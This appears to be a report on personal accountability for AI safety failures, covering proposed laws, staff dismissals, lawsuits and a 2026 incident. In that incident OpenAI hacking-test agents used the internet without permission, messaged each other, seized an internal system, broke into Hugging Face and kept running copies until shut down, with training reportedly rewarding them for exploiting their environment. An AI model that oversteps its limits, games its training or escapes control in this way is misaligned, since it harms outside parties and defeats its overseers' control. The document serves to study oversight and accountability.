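The liability that Hashim and colleagues describe falls on the developer. The SAFE AI Act could still affect individual staff, because an on-site evaluator might notice a missing test that only the engineer would otherwise know about. The White House has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Either measure could deter violations more than a larger fine would, if the evaluators or auditors can see the test logs.

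Congress could also weaken the state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a draft senators were negotiating in September would have imposed a duty of care on developers but overridden state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act began with a similar aim. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

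### Should executives answer personally?

Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the developer was complying. Legislators removed the perjury clause that August after industry objections, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The federal bill from Sanders and Casar goes much further, but it would punish the decision to build superintelligence at all, rather than careless testing.

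The usual objection to holding individual staff accountable is that no single person intends or foresees what a model does. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains the two parts of this objection. The first comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that a manufacturer lacks control over a machine that learns and behaves unpredictably, so society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap". The second is the problem of "many hands", in which a company does harm but so many people contributed that nobody is clearly to blame. AI agents make this worse, because a developer's instructions, a user's request and other agents can all shape one action.

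Krook imagines an AI agent that hires people through a freelance website to do separate parts of a crime. Perhaps none of them knows what the parts add up to, the user may have asked for something legal, and the agent can't have criminal intent. Krook would punish users who deliberately get around a model's safeguards. For developers, Krook favours corporate governance duties and offences that need no proof of intent. Aguirre wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems but would exempt developers of more limited and controllable ones.

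The objection that executives cannot foresee what a model will do is strong when an executive is charged with causing the model's behavior. It is much weaker when the executive is charged with approving a release knowing that a required test had not run, because checking the test log requires no prediction about the model. Assigning each duty to a named person in advance, as Britain's regulators did for banks, also addresses much of the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

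Following industry practice is not always a defence under negligence law. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but the court still found the owner careless, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, an executive could not safely defend skipping a test on the grounds that every other developer skips it too. Even so, a victim will usually sue the company, which has more money. A House Democrat's draft legislation to make such suits easier also targets developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

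A signed certificate would make the executive directly accountable. American law already requires one for company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can face up to ten years in prison, or twenty if they did so wilfully. The first chief executive charged under that law was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. Several of his former finance chiefs admitted taking part in the fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and he was acquitted in 2005.

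An AI executive could make the same defence. Before signing, a cautious executive would ask each manager to certify their own part, and each manager would ask their engineers to do the same. This could uncover a missing test before release, but it would also let the executive later claim to have been misled by any of the junior staff who signed.

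## Who has been punished at AI developers, and for what

American AI developers usually do not have to prove anything to anyone before dismissing an engineer who skips a safety test. No dismissal for that reason has become public. In most of the dismissals that are public, the company accused the employee of mishandling information.

| Who | Alleged conduct | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Copying confidential files out of the company | Dismissal |
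| Blake Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Publishing conversations with an unreleased chatbot | Dismissal |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Leaking information | Dismissal |
| An intern, ByteDance, 2024 | Sabotaging colleagues' model training | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| Unnamed staff, xAI, 2025 | Changing the Grok chatbot's instructions without approval | None announced |
| Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 | Nothing public | Dismissal |
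| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Mishandling sensitive information | Dismissal |
| An engineer, OpenAI, 2026 | Hiding a recording device in an executive conference room | Arrest |

Seven of the nine dismissals were over how staff handled information. None of the nine was for skipping a test, faking a record or approving a release that should not have gone ahead.

This pattern may have more to do with who talks to journalists than with what developers punish. Suppose a developer dismisses 20 people for leaking and 20 for skipping tests. Half of the leakers think they did the right thing and say so publicly, but only one of the test-skippers does. Outsiders would then see ten dismissals for leaking and one for skipping tests, though the developer punished both equally.

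A developer also has a legal reason to keep quiet about dismissing someone for a skipped test. California can now fine large developers for violating their own safety frameworks, and announcing the dismissal would come close to admitting a violation.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented safety failure at an AI developer is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which began in an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability. In August OpenAI published a technical report that dates what its staff knew and what they did:

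| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team had seen an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, then repaired and rebuilt it |
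| 7 July | They believed the repairs had dealt with the problem | Restarted the tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led them to connect the agents with a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | Stopped the hacking test and contacted Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | They were still finding copies of the models running | Shut them down, the last on 29 July |

The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff gave their advice and four days after the restart.

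The people who ordered the restart thought it was safer than it now appears. In its summary of findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know that the agents had been messaging each other, or what that meant. Another team had seen this almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

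The on-call staff who gave the advice of 27 June do not seem to have broken a rule, though they would be the easiest individuals to blame because there were only a few of them and OpenAI presumably knows who they were. OpenAI is only now writing down which kinds of behaviour must trigger an escalation, and who may pause, stop or restart a run. The staff might well pass the just culture test of whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same.

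The new rules would make a similar decision easier to punish. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a responder let a run continue for two hours without knowing whether the alert was false, an auditor could identify the violation from the timestamps.

Outsiders can't tell how carefully the staff weighed the risk in June and July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The independent review by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review began on the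 day the tests restarted, so it left out the sighting in May, the advice in June and the repairs in early July.

### The warnings to executives

A different set of decisions came to light on 29 September. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures (passage reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

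The on-call staff may have misjudged an alert, but the executives received a specific warning and gave the release date as their reason for going ahead. That looks more like knowingly accepting a risk, though it may not have broken any policy if the policy left the decision to them.

Better monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI calculated that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the two employees were asking for anything like that system.

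The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed more of the Times article in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). OpenAI staff said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. This suggests that the company could work out who was responsible, but it doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails or approved the restart.

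No penalty for anyone who made these decisions has become public. OpenAI's report refers to them by role, as "on-call response staff" or leaders, and its remedies concern systems and procedures. OpenAI may have concluded that everyone acted reasonably, or it may have withheld a bonus without disclosing it. The company itself has faced consequences, since it stopped work on the model mainly responsible and, according to 凤凰网, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wants the management replaced, and the board held liable if it does nothing.

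### Three dismissals in October

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a program manager who, according to the three researchers, coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

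OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

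The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, in their details, from each other's:

- Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She explained that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they had not done so.
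- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any, and called the stated reason a pretext.

On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's Astra model might be to monitor, and denied doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They also warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

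OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it had circulated the memo the day before the researchers published their letter.

OpenAI's position is more plausible than its critics sometimes allow. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to enforce its information rules strictly, even against people who think they are sharing information for safety. OpenAI may also be unable to give details without revealing the same information again or damaging the reputations of former employees who could sue. Its statement to NPR is compatible with Korbak's account, since a problem that "went beyond" work with an evaluator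 presumably included some of that work. The question is then whether Korbak shared more than he was supposed to.

The researchers have a strong complaint about how OpenAI treated them, even if OpenAI's account is right. Korbak could not answer an accusation that nobody had specified. Wang's account leaves open whether she read messages without a reason, which could be a deliberate breach, although her leftover access to the inbox was the IT department's mistake. A neutral hearing could have checked the server logs to see whether she opened any messages after the recruiting work ended, but most AI staff have no right to one.

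The lack of detail also weakens the deterrent. If Korbak sent METR a document he knew was off limits, OpenAI would want its staff to learn not to do that. Staff who know only that he worked with METR may conclude that working with METR is dangerous. If any contact looks risky, they have little reason to be careful about what they share.

In their first interview, on 23 October, Balesni and Korbak repeated that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators. No published evidence shows which account of the dismissals is right.

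### Earlier dismissals over information

The dispute resembles an earlier one at the same company. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave his account that June, which the blogger thezvi presented in *OpenAI #8* as only Aschenbrenner's side. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security after removing anything he thought sensitive. OpenAI objected that the document mentioned the company's planning for when it might build human-level AI. Aschenbrenner had also sent the board a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate, and he said the company told him the memo was part of the reason he was dismissed instead of warned. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

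Google dismissed Mitchell, who had helped lead its AI ethics research, in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Timnit Gebru, a colleague whose departure she had protested. In July 2022 Google dismissed Lemoine, an engineer who believed its LaMDA chatbot was conscious and had published his conversations with it. Google said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

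In all of these cases, the company could cite a rule about information, and the person could cite their earlier criticism of the company. Both explanations may be accurate. People who think their employer is ignoring a danger are more likely to look for evidence and show it to outsiders, and so to break confidentiality rules. Companies may also enforce those rules more strictly against critics. A researcher could tell the two apart by finding out how many employees had shared similar material without criticizing anyone, and what happened to them, but only the companies have those records.

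### Staff who changed Grok's instructions

In February 2025 users noticed that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about other things. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 one morning, violating company policy and bypassing the usual review. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day. It did not name the person who made the change or announce any penalty.

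If xAI punished anyone in February, the punishment didn't prevent the second change. The measures in May addressed the more basic problem that one person could alter what a chatbot told millions of users without anyone else's approval. xAI could have required a second approval after the first change. When Grok posted praise of Hitler that July, the company blamed an update that had revived old instructions, and it did not mention any individual.

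Kim's case is nearly the reverse. He was one of xAI's first employees and rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026, he alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for pressing it to make Grok safer. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says Ba abruptly dismissed him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that the suit followed a global outcry over people using Grok to digitally undress others.

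xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kim's allegations are therefore only one side of the story, and xAI may have had an ordinary reason to dismiss him. If he is right, though, the manager who ignored the safety rules was the one with the power to punish, and he used it on the person who wanted to follow them. Making dismissals easier would not help in a case like that. The suit seeks damages from the companies for retaliation and wrongful discharge.

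### Sabotage and a hidden recorder

Companies have been firmest with people they accuse of harming them on purpose. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It also informed his university and an industry association, and said that rumours of huge losses were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance said the intern denied responsibility, and in November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and an apology.

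The next month, he won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as lead author of research he had done partly at ByteDance. The dismissal clearly didn't end his standing in the field. Losing one job may be a fairly mild penalty for a talented researcher, as Shavell's model predicts for people other employers are eager to hire.

In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

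These two cases are among the clearest for personal accountability because the alleged acts are deliberate, identifiable and directed against the company. They are a poor guide to cases where an engineer skips a test to save the company time, which the engineer's manager may welcome.

### Executives in court

Some plaintiffs and state officials have gone over the heads of the staff and named executives. The cases with the clearest personal element are these:

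| Case | Executives named | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding mission | Altman and Brockman | A jury rejected it in May 2026 |
| Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death after he used Character.AI's chatbot | The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| The Raine family's suit over GPT-4o | Altman | No reported judgment |
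| Florida Attorney General's suit | Altman | No reported judgment, though the state has asked for a temporary injunction |
| Alabama Attorney General's investigation | Altman | Under way in early November 2026 |

Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, not about a safety rule. The Garcia case came closer, but it settled without a finding about what either founder did. None of these cases appears to have produced a judgment holding an executive personally responsible for a safety failure.

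*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and a group of states acting together, and separate inquiries by Alabama, California, Florida and Montana. Most concern OpenAI as a company. The exception is Alabama's, which its attorney general announced as an investigation into OpenAI and Altman.

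Executives who face these suits have lawyers, and probably insurance or an indemnity from the company. Still, a chief executive who has to explain under oath why a test took one week instead of several months has a reason to ask about the next test. The ten unnamed "John Doe" employees in the Raines' suit are worse off, because they could end up in the same case with much less money and much less say over the schedule.

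### The moral crumple zone

Many people who study automation expect the blame to fall on junior staff. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person closest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, that person takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

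One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The official account put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on what their instruments showed them.

In a later case that involved an AI developer directly, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, that Uber had poor safety procedures, and that the company had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

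Vasquez's case shows that a person can be at fault and still be a crumple zone. She caused only part of the failure, and it was unfair that she answered for all of it. Putting all the blame on her also left the road less safe than it might have been, because most people eventually do badly at watching a car that almost always drives correctly, and punishing one driver doesn't change that.

The idea of scapegoating fits the AI companies' record less well than one might expect. The closest case is xAI in February 2025, when Babuschkin publicly traced the fault to one employee's background. Even there, the employee had full control over the change and lacked control only over the missing review. If the ByteDance intern did what the company says, he committed sabotage and was not a scapegoat.

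The OpenAI dismissals don't fit the crumple-zone pattern either. Nobody at OpenAI has accused Korbak, Wang or Balesni of causing the break-in. If their account is true, they suffered retaliation, which is a different wrong and needs a different remedy. If OpenAI's account is true, the company enforced a rule about information. The on-call responders of 27 June, who would be obvious crumple zones, seem to have kept their jobs and their anonymity.

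That could change if a regulator or court looks for someone to blame. The responders' advice is recorded and dated, but pressure to finish testing on time may appear only in emails and conversations. Someone who reads the record quickly will find the responders first, much as prosecutors at Davis-Besse found the engineers whose names were on the documents.

### Whether "rogue agents" let managers off

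Nguyen and colleagues think companies and officials blamed the software for the Hugging Face break-in by calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned", as if the models had intentions of their own. They attribute a model's outputs to human decisions, because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and the limits on what they could do. They propose calling such failures "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary breakdowns in safeguards that a company can be held responsible for, like any others.

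Their main evidence is that 64 days passed between the sighting in May and the shutdown of the last model on 29 July, during which staff had several opportunities to stop. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved will help the company argue that the event was new and unforeseeable. They would rather begin by asking who was responsible for what.

This view has a lot of merit, and OpenAI's own findings give it some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Staff designed that training, though they didn't intend the result.

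But Nguyen and colleagues overstate the case against the individuals. They describe the June alert as "overridden" and the signs in May as "ignored". According to OpenAI's report, responders investigated the alert, found its source and misjudged how serious it was. "Overridden" would be the right word only if investigators showed that someone understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Nguyen and colleagues also write that no evidence suggests the agents could not be controlled. This is true in the sense that OpenAI eventually switched them off, but it doesn't follow that the staff on duty in June should have known what the agents would do in July.

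The two descriptions can both be true. Agents did things no one had told them to do, and people had decided how closely to watch them, how fast to test them and when to restart. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the attack itself because no one told the agents to carry it out, but that does not excuse a manager who refused a request for more monitoring.

Individuals should also have foreseen more as the summer went on. Before 26 May, an executive could reasonably say that agents had never done this. By 7 July, a team inside the company had seen them use the internet without permission, and responders had found them in control of an internal system. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July had a much weaker excuse, unless colleagues had failed to pass on what they knew. California's suit leaves room for a hundred defendants not yet named, and the state could use its power to demand documents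 to find out who approved the restart and what they had been told.
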